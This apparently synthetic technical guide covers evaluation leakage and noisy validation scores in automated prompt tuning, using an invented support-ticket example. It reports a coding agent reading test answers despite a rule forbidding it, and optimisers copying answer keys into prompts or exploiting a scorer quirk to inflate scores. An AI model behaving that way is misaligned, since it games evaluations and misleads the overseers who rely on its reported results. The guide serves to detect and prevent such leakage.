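# Preventing evaluation leakage and handling noisy scores in agent-driven prompt tuning

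## How an automated prompt-tuning loop works and where it can leak

A prompt is the text that tells a language model which task to do and how to do it. Seemingly trivial changes in wording can affect how often the model succeeds. Nobody can reliably predict the best wording, so people look for it by trial and error. They write a prompt, run it on examples with known answers, count the successes and revise it. Automated prompt tuning uses a program to repeat this cycle, often hundreds of times. In each round, a language model reads the results and writes the next version of the prompt, which the program then tests.

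The program ends by returning one prompt, usually with a score well above the starting one. That improvement can be false. Information from the evaluation examples may have reached the search, so that the prompt fits those examples and little else. The prompt may also have scored well by luck, because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and a small set of examples can happen to suit one prompt. Both problems are old in machine learning, but prompt tuning makes leaks easier because the model that writes the prompt can read any examples it is shown and copy their answers into the prompt word for word.

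Suppose a company wants a model to sort support tickets into categories such as billing or login trouble. It has 400 tickets from 160 customers, and staff have already labelled each one with the right category. An agent tunes the model's prompt. The figures in this invented example are calculated rather than measured.

In the ticket example, the model that sorts the tickets is the *task model*. The language model or agent that reads results and writes new prompts is the *optimiser*. Each version of the prompt is a *candidate*, and one run of the task model on one ticket with one candidate is a *rollout*. A few lines of code can score a rollout here by comparing the category with the label. For tasks with free-text answers, a language model called a *judge* often does the grading. The loop proposes a candidate, runs it, scores it, selects, and repeats. One complete search, from the starting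 prompt to a chosen winner, is an *optimisation run*.

### Three data sets

The company splits its tickets three ways, according to what the optimiser may see.

| Data set | Tickets | What the optimiser may see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback set | 150 | Tickets, labels, outputs, scores, comments | Finding out what to change |
| Validation set | 50 | Scores only | Comparing candidates |
| Test set | 200 | Nothing | Measuring the finally chosen prompt |

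The company wants to know the *held-out gain*, which is the improvement over the starting prompt on tickets that played no part in the search. It can measure this gain only on the test set.

Published work uses much the same division under other names. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gave optimisers full access to the text and labels of a training set, and let them track scores on a validation set but not see its contents. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents to answer, it used 150 training, 300 validation and 300 test examples. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) defines its sets by what the optimiser can see. The optimiser gets inputs, outcomes and full records of each run on the development set, one aggregate score on the validation set, and nothing from the test set until it has nominated its final candidate.

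### GEPA, step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is the algorithm that Agrawal and colleagues introduced. It is also part of DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls. Applied to the tickets, it works like this:

1. Run the starting prompt on all 50 validation tickets and store the score for each ticket.
2. Choose a parent. For every validation ticket, find the candidates with the highest score on it. Throw out any candidate that another one matches or beats everywhere and beats somewhere. Draw one of the rest at random, with a probability proportional to the number of tickets on which it is best or joint best.
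3. Draw a small batch from the feedback set (three tickets in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments) and run the parent on it. Keep the outputs, any reasoning, the scores and the written comments on each answer.
4. Give all of this to the optimiser, together with the current prompt, and ask for a better prompt.
5. Run the new candidate, the child, on the same three tickets. If its average does not beat the parent's, discard it.
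6. Otherwise run it on all 50 validation tickets, store the scores and add it to the pool.
7. Go back to step 2 until the budget is gone, then return the candidate with the best validation average.

Step 2 is the "Pareto" part of GEPA. Suppose candidate A gets tickets 1 and 2 right, and candidate B gets 2, 3 and 4 right. A greedy search would always build on B. GEPA picks A two times in five, because A is best or joint best on two tickets and B on three. Building on A can help because A may contain an instruction for ticket 1 that B lacks. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two rules using Qwen3 8B on four tasks. The average gain was 12.4 points with the Pareto rule and 6.1 with the greedy one.

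*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) traces a run in which GEPA tuned a prompt for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Two proposals failed on their small batch, and GEPA dropped them without a full validation pass. A later proposal did better than the leader on some validation problems but worse on average, so GEPA kept it as a possible parent but did not select it as the winner.

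Validation uses most of the rollouts. Suppose the ticket run makes 40 proposals and half survive step 5. The small batches use 40 × 6 = 240 rollouts. Validation uses 50 for the starting prompt and 20 × 50 = 1,000 for the survivors, so 1,050 of the 1,290 rollouts, or 81%, go to the same 50 tickets. GEPA scores each of those tickets 21 times. Agrawal and colleagues also report that validation used most of their rollouts.

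How the optimiser uses its three tickets depends a good deal on its instructions. The standard GEPA instruction for step 4 is to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt, because the task model may not have that information later. This is sensible for a rule such as "refund requests over 30 days old go to billing" but less so for the label of one particular ticket, and the instruction doesn't distinguish between the two.

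### When the optimiser is an agent

In GEPA, ordinary code decides what the optimiser reads, whereas an agent with files and a shell decides for itself. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent rewrite an entire *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model. The agent works in a folder that holds the code, scores and run records of every earlier candidate. In their most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per iteration. They estimate that one evaluation could produce up to 10 million tokens of material, compared with about 8,000 for GEPA.

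Letting the agent read full run records can improve the search. On text classification, Lee and colleagues' search produced candidates with a median accuracy of 50.0% when the agent had those records, and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. A company that withholds those records from its optimiser will probably get a worse prompt.

An agent with shell access can read any file its permissions allow. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a science-question benchmark and a written rule against looking at test data, but nothing enforced the rule. While waiting for an evaluation to finish, the agent printed a test question and its answer to check how the dataset was laid out. The agent need not have intended to cheat, since programmers commonly print a row to inspect an unfamiliar file.

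An optimiser's memory can prolong a leak. The optimiser in *StarHarness* (2026) keeps a ledger that carries scores, outcomes on single tasks, accepted ideas and discarded attempts into later iterations, which helps it avoid repeating failures. But if a held-out answer is written to such a ledger, the optimiser can still read it for the rest of the search, even after someone fixes the permissions.

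### Where held-out information can enter

Held-out information can leak in two ways. In *feedback leakage*, the optimiser receives the contents of held-out items, such as reference answers, as text or files. In *reward leakage*, scores, rankings or accept-or-reject decisions carry information about held-out items into the search.

Some reward leakage from the validation set is built into the loop. GEPA uses scores on the 50 validation tickets to choose the parents in step 2 and the winner in step 7, so the search drifts towards prompts that suit those tickets, even though the optimiser never reads them. The validation score is therefore no longer a fair measure of the winner. No leakage from the test set is acceptable, and a team can avoid it by scoring candidates on other data. In *SeekJudge* (2026), which describes a judge for agents that operate computers, the coding agent Claude Code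 searches for better prompts and scores them on fixed sets of reference examples, never on the benchmarks' answers.

Comment text, which enters at steps 3 and 4, is the most direct route for feedback leakage. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises users to include reference solutions in comments and hold nothing back. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, DSPy puts the comment verbatim into the optimiser's instructions. This is fine for the 150 feedback tickets, but it can leak test labels if the code that writes the comments can see other tickets. For example, a judge might explain each mistake by looking up the most similar labelled ticket among all 400. If ticket 312 is in the test set, the comment "Compare ticket 312, which is billing" reveals its label.

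Leaks through shared files and caches are harder to spot because people rarely think of these as part of the loop. A cache of model outputs may hold rollouts on validation tickets alongside rollouts on feedback tickets, in a folder that an agent can search. Saved runs can also leak, because GEPA resumes automatically when it finds an earlier state in its run folder. If the company reshuffles its tickets across the splits after Monday's run but keeps the same folder, Tuesday's run starts from prompts that the optimiser wrote after reading tickets that are now in the test set.

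Test data can also leak through overlapping items. Suppose the 400 tickets came from 160 customers, 80 of whom sent two each and 80 of whom sent three. If the company splits the tickets at random, about 52% of the test tickets will come from a customer who also has a ticket in the feedback set. Someone who writes twice about the same failed export tends to use the same words, so the optimiser can learn from a near-copy of a test ticket even if nobody has opened the test file.

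The last entry point for leakage is the person in charge. If a run's test score disappoints them, they may adjust the comments or the starting prompt and run the search again. Each time they do this, they use the test set to help choose the prompt, which is what the validation set is for. This is reward leakage through a human, and file permissions cannot prevent it.

It also leaves no visible trace in the result, as Tom Silver (2026) showed in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*. Silver took 10 planning tasks about operating a lift, written in a formal planning language, and tuned two prompts for GPT-4.1 by hand, one for a high score and the other for a low one. One prompt asks the model to plan step by step, explain its reasoning and give the plan in a set format, with a short example. The other asks it to imagine narrating a story in which the actions unfold, and to summarise the plan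 at the end. Either could pass for a reasonable researcher's first attempt. The story prompt solved 80% of the tasks and the step-by-step prompt solved 30%, which is probably the reverse of what most readers would expect.

It is unclear how much better the story prompt really is. The difference between eight and three successes out of 10 would just miss the usual 5% significance threshold even for two prompts picked in advance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.07), and Silver kept adjusting these two until they reached their scores. Some of the gap may well be luck that would vanish on 10 new tasks. This hardly weakens the demonstration, because a reader who sees only the final prompt and its score cannot tell whether the score came from luck, honest engineering or tuning on the test set. Reporting how many versions somebody tried, and on which examples, would help more than the standard practice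 of publishing the final prompt.

Fixing a stopping point in advance removes some of the temptation to keep tuning. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) is written for social scientists who label texts with a model, a task very close to sorting tickets. It recommends deciding before any tuning what level of agreement with human labels would be good enough for the purpose, and stopping once that level is reached.

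### Memorisation, leakage and selection optimism

A tuned prompt can do worse on new data for different reasons. People tend to call them all overfitting, but it helps to distinguish them because their remedies differ.

Memorisation means that the prompt contains details of specific feedback items. GEPA's developers describe this as normal in early rounds and say that later prompts become more general. Some of it can survive to the end. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a check of 48 final prompts found item-specific content in three. On its own, memorised content is mostly clutter. A line giving the right category for one feedback ticket makes the prompt longer but cannot raise the score on tickets that the optimiser never saw. It may not even help on tickets that the optimiser did see. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a memorised answer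 key did not improve the prompt's score on the questions it covered.

Memorisation does harm when the memorised items also count in the score. This happens by default in DSPy's GEPA, which uses the training set for validation if the user doesn't supply a separate validation set. Suppose 150 tickets are used for both, and the starting prompt gets 120 of them right. By default, DSPy leaves tickets with a perfect score out of the batch that the optimiser reads, so the optimiser works from the 30 failures. If it lists those 30 tickets with their labels in the prompt, and the task model follows the list, accuracy rises from 80% to 100% on the original tickets but stays at 80% on new ones.

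When only performance on the given tasks matters, fitting them closely is the aim. GEPA offers a search mode for such cases, such as speeding up a fixed list of computing routines. Lee and colleagues took a similar approach in one experiment, searching and scoring on the same 89 programming tasks. They argued that a separate split would have left too little signal, and they checked the resulting harnesses for task-specific text. Their score is weaker evidence of performance on new tasks than on those 89.

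*Selection optimism* is the amount by which the winner's score overstates its true quality because the search picked it for that score. It is a quantity, measured in points, whereas leakage is a route that information takes, and it can arise without memorised text or a forbidden file. Suppose the company writes 20 prompts that are all exactly 80% accurate and tests each on 50 validation tickets. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of 5.7 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score around 90% on average, an apparent gain of 10 points. In practice the inflation is smaller, because every prompt is tested on the same 50 tickets and the errors are partly shared. Part of the luck is *item variance*, which comes from the choice of tickets in the set, and part is *response variance*, the change in score when the same prompt runs again on the same ticket.

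*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in GEPA by running it on text-classification tasks and also scoring the returned prompts on 600 held-out items. With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 scored rollouts, the gain on TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, was 38.8 points on the validation items and 19.2 on the held-out items. On Banking77, where the task is to sort customers' banking queries and is the closest to the ticket case, the gain was 18.8 points on the validation items and 1.2 on the held-out items, with a standard error of 1.7 for the held-out gain. A team that trusted the validation score would have shipped the Banking77 prompt as a large improvement, even though it may not have been an improvement at all.

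With 256 validation items, the apparent and real gains differed by at most 3 points. The comparison is not quite clean, because the larger set used up the budget so quickly that GEPA had found only three candidates, and picking the best of so few inflates the score less. Hu and Tang therefore extended the runs to 2,250 rollouts, by which point GEPA had 91 candidates with 16 items and 9 with 256. On Banking77, the validation score then overstated the gain by 18.8 points with 16 items and by 3.7 with 256. The gains that Agrawal and colleagues published come from separate test sets, so this problem does not undermine them. The company's 50 validation tickets are much nearer to 16 than to 256, so it should expect the validation score of its winning prompt to be too high even if nothing has leaked from the test set.

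## Choosing what the optimiser may read: answers in the feedback text

Before the company starts its search, it has to decide what the optimiser will read about each of the 150 feedback tickets. Suppose a customer writes that they can't open last month's invoice because the site rejects their password, and the task model files the ticket under billing. The right category is login trouble. The code that comments on the mistake could return any of these:

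1. "Score: 0."
2. "Score: 0. Choose the category by what needs fixing. The customer mentions an invoice, but nothing is wrong with it."
3. "Score: 0. The correct category is login trouble."

With only the bare score, the optimiser has to guess what went wrong. The second comment explains the mistake without giving the label. The third gives the label, which the optimiser can turn into a general rule or copy into the prompt next to the ticket.

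GEPA's developers recommend including reference solutions in the feedback and warn that a score alone "can significantly hurt optimization quality". They also suggest explaining in each training example why its label is right. This advice makes sense for the search, since an optimiser can hardly fix a fault it can't identify. But the same feedback gives the optimiser everything it needs to write an answer key into the prompt. GEPA's standard instruction to record domain-specific facts encourages this, and *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) also describes that instruction in version 0.0.7 of the package.

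### An answer key that filled half the prompt

Lumer and colleagues tracked one such answer key through a whole GEPA search, which tuned a research agent's two prompts, one for planning and writing and the other for searching. The agent looks up a question in a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A report scores 0 if its answer is wrong. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of four citation checks: whether the links work (25%), whether the cited pages are relevant (30%), whether they support the claims (30%) and whether the numbering is correct (15%). The comments included the result of each check and the judge's reasons for marking down the weakest citations.

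There were 24 feedback tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, with no topic in more than one set. GEPA used 240 rollouts and ended with seven candidate prompts, including the starting prompt. The winning prompt raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. It raised the test score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107), so the validation score overstated the improvement by a factor of 2.6.

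The winner also contained an answer key. It listed feedback questions word for word, with their answers and source addresses, under titles such as "Known Benchmark Facts". The key took up about 1,700 of the 3,600 words in the two prompts. It grew from 24% of the text after the first accepted edit to 48% in the winner. GEPA's developers say that prompts lose such details as the search goes on, so a longer search might have trimmed it.

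Selection optimism is a more likely cause of the inflated validation score than the key. GEPA picked the best of seven candidates on only 24 tasks, using a judge whose scores vary. The key and the validation score do rise together across the seven candidates (r = 0.83), but the key held answers to feedback questions. The validation questions were about other topics, so the task model could not look up their answers in the key.

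Lumer and colleagues then checked whether the answer key at least helped on the questions it came from. On the 24 feedback questions, the winning prompt beat the starting prompt by 0.090, about the same as on unrelated test questions. The gain was 0.089 on the half whose topics had answers in the prompt and 0.090 on the other half. Several of the copied answers disagreed with the dataset's reference answers, so the optimiser may have taken them from the agent's own reports.

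This evidence is weaker than it looks because each question had only one rollout. Judging by the spread of results on the test tasks, a gain measured on 24 questions has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so the true gain on the feedback questions could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.22. The best estimate is that the key had no effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

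Two more optimisation runs with the same settings also produced real improvements. The held-out gains in the three runs were 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112, and the confidence interval excluded zero each time. The validation gains were 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147. On average the validation gain was twice the held-out gain, but the gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160, so a team can't correct a validation score by subtracting a fixed amount.

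Much of what GEPA found was advice a person could have written: put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the page supports the claim, and cite only pages from the collection. To test these rules alone, Lumer and colleagues removed the answer key and two examples containing answers from the winning prompt. On 100 test tasks, the starting prompt scored 0.684, the rules alone 0.731, and the full winning prompt 0.767.

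Lumer and colleagues conclude that the rules recover about 57% of the gain and that the remaining 0.036 may be noise. The confidence interval for that remainder runs from −0.021 to 0.096, so removing the answers could also have done some harm. A team would need about 540 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.036. Lumer and colleagues had 500 test tasks available, so running the trimmed prompt on all of them would have come close to that number.

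### When a copied answer pays

The answer key could not have helped much in that experiment, because the model already answered 22 of the 24 feedback questions correctly with the starting prompt, and the rest of the score depended on citations. Correcting the other two answers could have added at most 0.083 to the average score. In ticket sorting, by contrast, the score depends only on the label.

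In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tuned a prompt for a task closer to the ticket case, a yes-or-no decision on whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay. Tuning raised the number of correct answers on 64 test questions from 44 to 47 when the optimiser could not see those questions, and from 44 to 61 (95.3%) when it received them as feedback. This was a single small diagnostic, and the additional questions may also have taught the optimiser some general rules. But general rules alone seem unlikely to explain a gain of 17 questions instead of 3.

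If the same customers have tickets in both the feedback and validation sets, copied labels can also raise the company's validation score. Lumer and colleagues expect optimisers to copy more in narrow domains, where the same names and facts keep coming up, and a support desk is a very narrow domain.

An answer key in the prompt can also cause problems after launch. If the company moves failed exports from billing to technical support, a memorised entry will keep sending them to billing. The prompt would also include one customer's words whenever the model sorted another customer's ticket.

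### How much detail the search needs

The most drastic way to keep answers out of the comments is to omit the comments entirely. Lumer and colleagues tried this in an experiment on scoring. They ran GEPA twice in each of four set-ups, then scored all the resulting prompts the same way on 120 test tasks.

| Set-up | Validation gain | Held-out gain | Spread between the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on each check, fine-grained scores | +0.118 | +0.075 | 0.037 |
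| The same, with only three score levels | +0.150 | +0.079 | 0.079 |
| The same as the first, with each output scored three times | +0.109 | +0.059 | 0.018 |
| One overall number instead of comments | +0.040 | −0.021 | 0.030 |

When its only feedback was a score, GEPA either accepted no new prompt or found one that improved the validation score but did worse on the test tasks. Two runs and 120 tasks are too few to show that bare scores make prompts worse, since a change of −0.021 is well within the noise. A safer conclusion is that bare scores did not help the search. Scoring each output three times made the runs more alike, but it tripled the number of judge calls and did not improve the held-out gain.

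Without the comments, the optimiser lost both the diagnosis of each fault and anything the judge had quoted, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered. The diagnosis seems more likely, because each rule that GEPA found addresses a fault the comments named, such as a broken link or a page that didn't support its claim. An optimiser can write a rule like "check that the page supports the claim" without seeing the reference answer.

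Zhou and Cheng (2026) made a broader comparison in *What Should the Reflector See?*, where "reflector" means the optimiser. They used one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as both optimiser and task model, and varied what the optimiser read or wrote in a search similar to GEPA. Two of the five datasets covered mathematics, and the others covered science, multi-document questions (HotpotQA) and following instructions. The table shows gains in percentage points on held-out questions. The last column, calculated from their results, leaves out LiveBench-Math, a set of competition and advanced mathematics problems where some gains were very large.

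| What the optimiser reads | Mean gain | Mean gain without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| A balanced mix of failures and successes | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| No examples in odd rounds, random examples in even rounds | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Random examples, with an instruction to record subject knowledge | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| No examples, though code tests each candidate on some | 4.5 | 2.5 |
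| Random examples, with a ban on recording subject knowledge | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Random examples | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Random examples, with a judge picking the candidate | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| No examples, and no such test | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Each result comes from a single search, and the score of an unchanged prompt moved by more than a point between evaluations, so the exact order means little. The search did notably well even when the optimiser saw no examples, provided that code tested its proposals on some. This setup also prevents the optimiser from copying tickets, since it never reads any. For a familiar task like sorting support tickets, the company could try this first and add comments only if the search stalls.

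Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, but most of it came from a 33.7-point gain on LiveBench-Math. Part of the LiveBench-Math gain may have come from a quirk of the scorer. Some questions ask the solver to write its chosen letter five times. Judging by a comment quoted in one of the evolved prompts, the scorer marked "EEEEE" wrong and required "E". The winning failures-only prompt instructs the task model to put a single letter in the answer box and ignore the request for five.

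No held-out test would catch this, because the same scorer marks the test questions. If one of the company's annotators had always put password resets under billing, comments that reveal the labels would teach the optimiser to do the same, and the test score would go up. Someone who knows the task has to read the winning prompt to notice the mistake.

Zhou and Cheng's ban on subject knowledge is the nearest thing in the literature to a controlled test of a rule against copying. Under the ban, the optimiser had to describe only the method, so that nobody could tell from the prompt whether the examples were about organic chemistry or number theory. Scores were 0.9 points lower on average with the ban than with an instruction to record subject knowledge. They were 6.2 points lower on HotpotQA but slightly higher on three of the other four datasets. The HotpotQA gap may be partly due to chance,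 because the search with the ban never selected a new prompt over the starting one.

The ban also did not make validation scores more reliable. They overstated the test gain by 2.5 points with the ban and by 2.7 with the opposite instruction, which fits Lumer and colleagues' view that selection causes most of the overstatement. A ban this wide would also be wrong for the ticket classifier, because it would exclude "refund requests over 30 days old go to billing", the kind of knowledge the prompt should contain.

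Giving the optimiser more detail about individual items can make its edits tidier without improving the result. Mitra and Mahmud record which items each edit fixes and which it breaks, because an average can hide many of these changes. In one of their hearsay runs, the final prompt fixed seven test questions and broke six, a net gain of one over the starting prompt. In a further experiment, they compared runs where the optimiser saw lists of fixed and broken items, including validation questions with their correct answers, with runs where it saw only the current feedback results.

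With the lists, an average of 3.1 feedback questions changed between right and wrong each round, compared with 5.2 without them. Test accuracy fell either way, by 5.3 points with the lists and 5.7 without. There were five runs of each kind on one dataset, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. But steadier edits are a weak reason to reveal the contents of a validation set, and the company can keep such lists for its staff without showing them to the optimiser.

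### Detecting copied text

Careful comments and instructions can only discourage copying, and sometimes the search itself rewards it. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) wanted to produce advice for people who ask models vague questions. To test a piece of advice, they gave it to a model they call the prompt writer, along with a vague question and its reference answer, which stood in for what a real user would know. The prompt writer produced a fuller question, and another model answered it without seeing anything else. GEPA then revised the advice to improve those answers.

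Putting the answer in the prompt is the easiest way to get a right answer. Richter and colleagues found that some advice led the prompt writer to do this by accident, and GEPA favoured that advice because it scored well. On programming tasks, a search without safeguards ended with advice to describe the reference program's exact steps, down to the loop bounds and comparison operators. They never saw advice that openly told the prompt writer to copy the answer.

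Their detector breaks each text into overlapping six-character sequences. It takes the sequences that are in the reference answer but not in the original question, and calculates what share of them appears in the fuller question. Suppose the answer contains 200 different sequences, of which 50 are also in the original question. If the fuller question contains 60 of the remaining 150, the overlap is 60/150 = 0.40.

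Whether 0.40 is too much depends on the task, because a good question and its answer share some vocabulary. Richter and colleagues therefore measured the overlap in questions that were already complete and set the limit at the 99th percentile. The limits were 0.25 for programming, 0.30 and 0.45 for two sets of mathematics questions, and 0.40 for medicine. The prompt writer gets eight attempts to stay within the limit. If they all fail, the system uses the original question.

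Before any optimisation, the detector rejected between 3.1% and 10.0% of the fuller questions, depending on the task. It can miss a bare conclusion such as "The correct answer is D", because the phrase is such a small part of a long worked answer. Richter and colleagues added a list of such phrases, which raised the highest rejection rate to 18.0%. They also asked another model to reconstruct the reference answers from the fuller questions, and it had less success when GEPA had run with the detector. This reconstruction test can catch reworded answers, which the detector can't, but they considered it too expensive to run throughout a search.

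The detector checks the fuller questions but not the advice that GEPA evolves. Richter and colleagues read the final advice themselves and reported no leaked answers. But their published programming advice spells out the logic of three specific functions under the heading "Example patterns seen in references". Searching the advice for text from the reference answers might have caught this.

Mitra and Mahmud checked their final prompts for any run of eight consecutive words that also appeared in the files of training and test questions. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had no match, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a true-or-false answer pattern. They had also instructed the optimiser not to reuse the scenario of any question it had seen, even with the names changed. They did not run the optimiser without that rule, so it is unclear whether the rule explains the lack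 of copied text. The check would also have missed a reworded scenario.

Lumer and colleagues suggest deducting points from a candidate's score when it shares text with the feedback questions, but they did not test this. They also point to the optimiser SkillOpt, whose instructions forbid task-specific values. Rejecting a candidate outright is easier to set up than a deduction, because nobody has to decide how many points of accuracy to deduct for a copied sentence.

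### A procedure for the ticket classifier

None of these experiments directly compares comments that include the reference answer with equally detailed comments that omit it. The case for omitting it is that the useful rules seem to come from the diagnosis, and that copying a label helps more in ticket sorting than copying an answer helped the research agent. The company can act on this in four steps.

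Feedback comments can name the fault without giving the correct category. Staff first write down the criteria behind the labels, such as "choose the category by what needs fixing". A judge then reads the ticket, the task model's answer and the label, and writes a comment naming the criterion the answer broke. If the comment contains the correct category, code rejects it and the judge writes a new one.

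This won't keep every label from the optimiser. It can infer the label whenever an answer is marked correct, and if there were only two categories, it could infer the label from a wrong answer too. This matters little because labels in the feedback set are not secret. The aim is to give the optimiser something more useful to write down. Where a category depends on an arbitrary convention, such as sending refund requests to billing after 30 days, the comment should state the convention, because the optimiser could not work it out for itself.

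Users can add a rule against copying by replacing GEPA's standard instruction. GEPA's developers give "avoid including specific values from feedback" as an example of such a constraint. In DSPy, users can make this change through the instruction proposer setting. DSPy recommends the default proposer for most users, but that default is the source of the request for domain-specific facts.

That constraint, as worded, would be too strict here because "30 days" is a specific value. A better rule for the tickets would be: "Write rules that apply to tickets you have not seen. Do not include names, ticket numbers, or the wording or story of any ticket." The optimiser could then include the refund rule but not the answer key.

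Before each candidate prompt gets its first validation run, code should search it for any eight-word sequence that also appears in the 150 feedback tickets, ignoring sequences that were already in the starting prompt. The search needs no rollouts. It catches a candidate that quotes "our March export stopped at row 5000 again" from a ticket but misses one that paraphrases it as "a spring download that cut off partway", so somebody should still read the winning prompt.

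Many tickets are too short for an eight-word match, so the company can use Richter and colleagues' six-character sequences for those. It can use the 50 validation tickets to set a limit suited to its own data. The optimiser has never read them, so their overlap with a candidate shows how much shared wording to expect without copying. A feedback ticket with far more overlap than that is worth checking. The search should also cover the test tickets, but it should run where the optimiser can't reach it. A distinctive match there means that two tickets are nearly identical or that test data has leaked, and staff should stop the run and find out which. They should not tell the optimiser about the match, because that would also leak test data.

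To check whether the winning prompt relies on memorised answers, the company makes a copy, deletes anything that looks like a memorised ticket, and runs both versions on the feedback and validation tickets. If accuracy drops from 95% to 85% on the feedback tickets but stays at 84% on the validation tickets, the deleted passages were supplying answers to the feedback tickets. If accuracy drops on both sets, the passages probably contained a rule worth keeping, and someone should rewrite it in general terms.

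Fifty validation tickets are enough to detect only a large effect. If the two versions' results differ on five of them, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the validation result doesn't clearly favour either version, the company should keep the shorter one, which costs less to run and contains no customer's words. The company has to choose a version before anyone opens the test set.

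## Splitting the data so that a held-out score measures transfer

To be a good test, the test tickets have to be hidden from the optimiser and also differ from the feedback tickets in the way that next month's tickets will. If most test tickets have a near-duplicate in the feedback set, a high test score mainly shows that the prompt can handle near-duplicates.

Whoever splits the data has to choose a unit that stays whole and goes into only one set. The choice depends on what will be new in the inputs the prompt is used on after launch.

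| What will be new after launch | Unit of the split | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the individual items | Item | Receipts from the same ten suppliers |
| The people who write | Customer | Tickets from new clients |
| The subject matter | Topic | Questions to a research agent |
| The codebase | Repository | A coding agent for many firms |
| The period | Block of time | Tickets after a product launch |

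For their research agent, Lumer and colleagues grouped questions by source article and assigned each group to a single set. The feedback and validation sets had 12 topics each, and the test set had 254.

How to split the data depends on who will send future tickets. If the 160 customers are nearly all the customers the company will ever have, it should tune on older tickets and test on the latest ones. If the company is growing quickly, most future tickets will come from new customers, so it should split by customer. The rest of this section assumes that the company is growing quickly.

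### Splitting the tickets by customer

A random split by ticket can put the same customer's tickets in different sets. As calculated earlier, about 52% of the test tickets would come from a customer who also has a ticket in the feedback set, and 65% from a customer who has one in the feedback or validation set. Only about 30 of the 160 customers would have all their tickets in the test set.

This can inflate the result a good deal. Suppose the starting prompt gets 80% of all tickets right. The tuned prompt gets 92% right for customers whose other tickets the optimiser has read, because it has picked up their vocabulary, and 84% for everyone else. The random split gives a test score of 0.52 × 92 + 0.48 × 84 = 88%, a gain of 8 points, but the gain for new customers is only 4 points.

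Splitting by customer takes a few lines of code:

1. Put the 80 customers with two tickets in one list and the 80 with three in another.
2. Shuffle both lists.
3. From each list, assign 30 customers to the feedback set, 10 to the validation set and 40 to the test set.
4. Save the assignments, and use them to place any later ticket from the same customer.

The sets still contain 150, 50 and 200 tickets, now from 60, 20 and 80 customers. With real data, the sizes will usually be slightly off. Staff should check that every category appears in every set, because 20 customers may not include anyone with a rare problem. If a category is missing, they can reshuffle, as long as no one has seen a score yet.

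### Near-duplicates and synthetic tickets

When exports fail for an afternoon, 15 different customers may report it in nearly the same words. To find such tickets, code can strip out greetings, signatures, names and numbers, then compare every pair (only 79,800 for 400 tickets) using the six-character sequences described earlier. The company can then link any two tickets that share a customer or closely match, and treat each linked group as one unit. Someone should look through the largest groups, because a chain of weak matches can join tickets that have little in common.

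The company doesn't need to delete the duplicates, since outages will produce them after launch too. Fifteen reports of one outage can all go in the test set as long as none is in the feedback set. But as evidence, they count for closer to one ticket than to 15.

A team creates duplicates when it generates synthetic items. Suppose the company asks a model for ten variants of each ticket and then splits the resulting 4,400 tickets at random in the same proportions. More than 99% of the test tickets would come from the same original as at least one feedback ticket. The company should split first, and then generate variants from the feedback tickets only.

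Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, followed this rule and then checked for accidental copies. Their optimiser, Forge, sorts the task model's failures on training examples into types, and an agent writes new training examples for each type. The agent never starts from a validation or test item, but it could still recreate one by chance, because for HotpotQA it writes questions from the same Wikipedia index that the task model searches.

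For the audit, the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, compared every generated example with the validation and test sets. An example counted as a match only if it was the same question in different words, not if it just shared a topic or pattern of reasoning. Yuan and Qian then checked a random 10% by hand, and neither check found a match.

The audit is a sensible precaution, but it has limits. GPT-5.5 was also the optimiser model in the main experiments, so it may miss the same matches when screening examples as when writing them. The manual check covered a tenth of the added examples, which is about 23 of the 234 that Forge added across the four benchmarks for which Yuan and Qian give counts. Finding no match in a sample that small rules out only a match rate above about 12%. Their definition of a match would also be too narrow for the tickets, where two differently worded reports of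 one outage should go in the same split.

### How many items each set needs

OPRO, a prompt optimiser from 2023, used no validation set by default. Current advice is to have one, but the recommended sizes differ widely. GEPA's developers suggest 80% for training and 20% for validation when there are more than 200 items, and an even split when there are fewer. DSPy's developers suggest 20% for training and 80% for validation, which they note is often the reverse of the split used for neural networks. The test set is separate in both cases.

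The table applies this advice to the company's 200 non-test tickets. As in the earlier example, the search makes 40 proposals, half of which reach validation. The last column gives the standard error of one candidate's validation score when its true accuracy is 80%.

| Split | Feedback | Validation | Rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, more than 200 items | 160 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.3 points |
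| The company's split | 150 | 50 | 1,290 | 5.7 points |
| GEPA, fewer than 200 items | 100 | 100 | 2,340 | 4.0 points |
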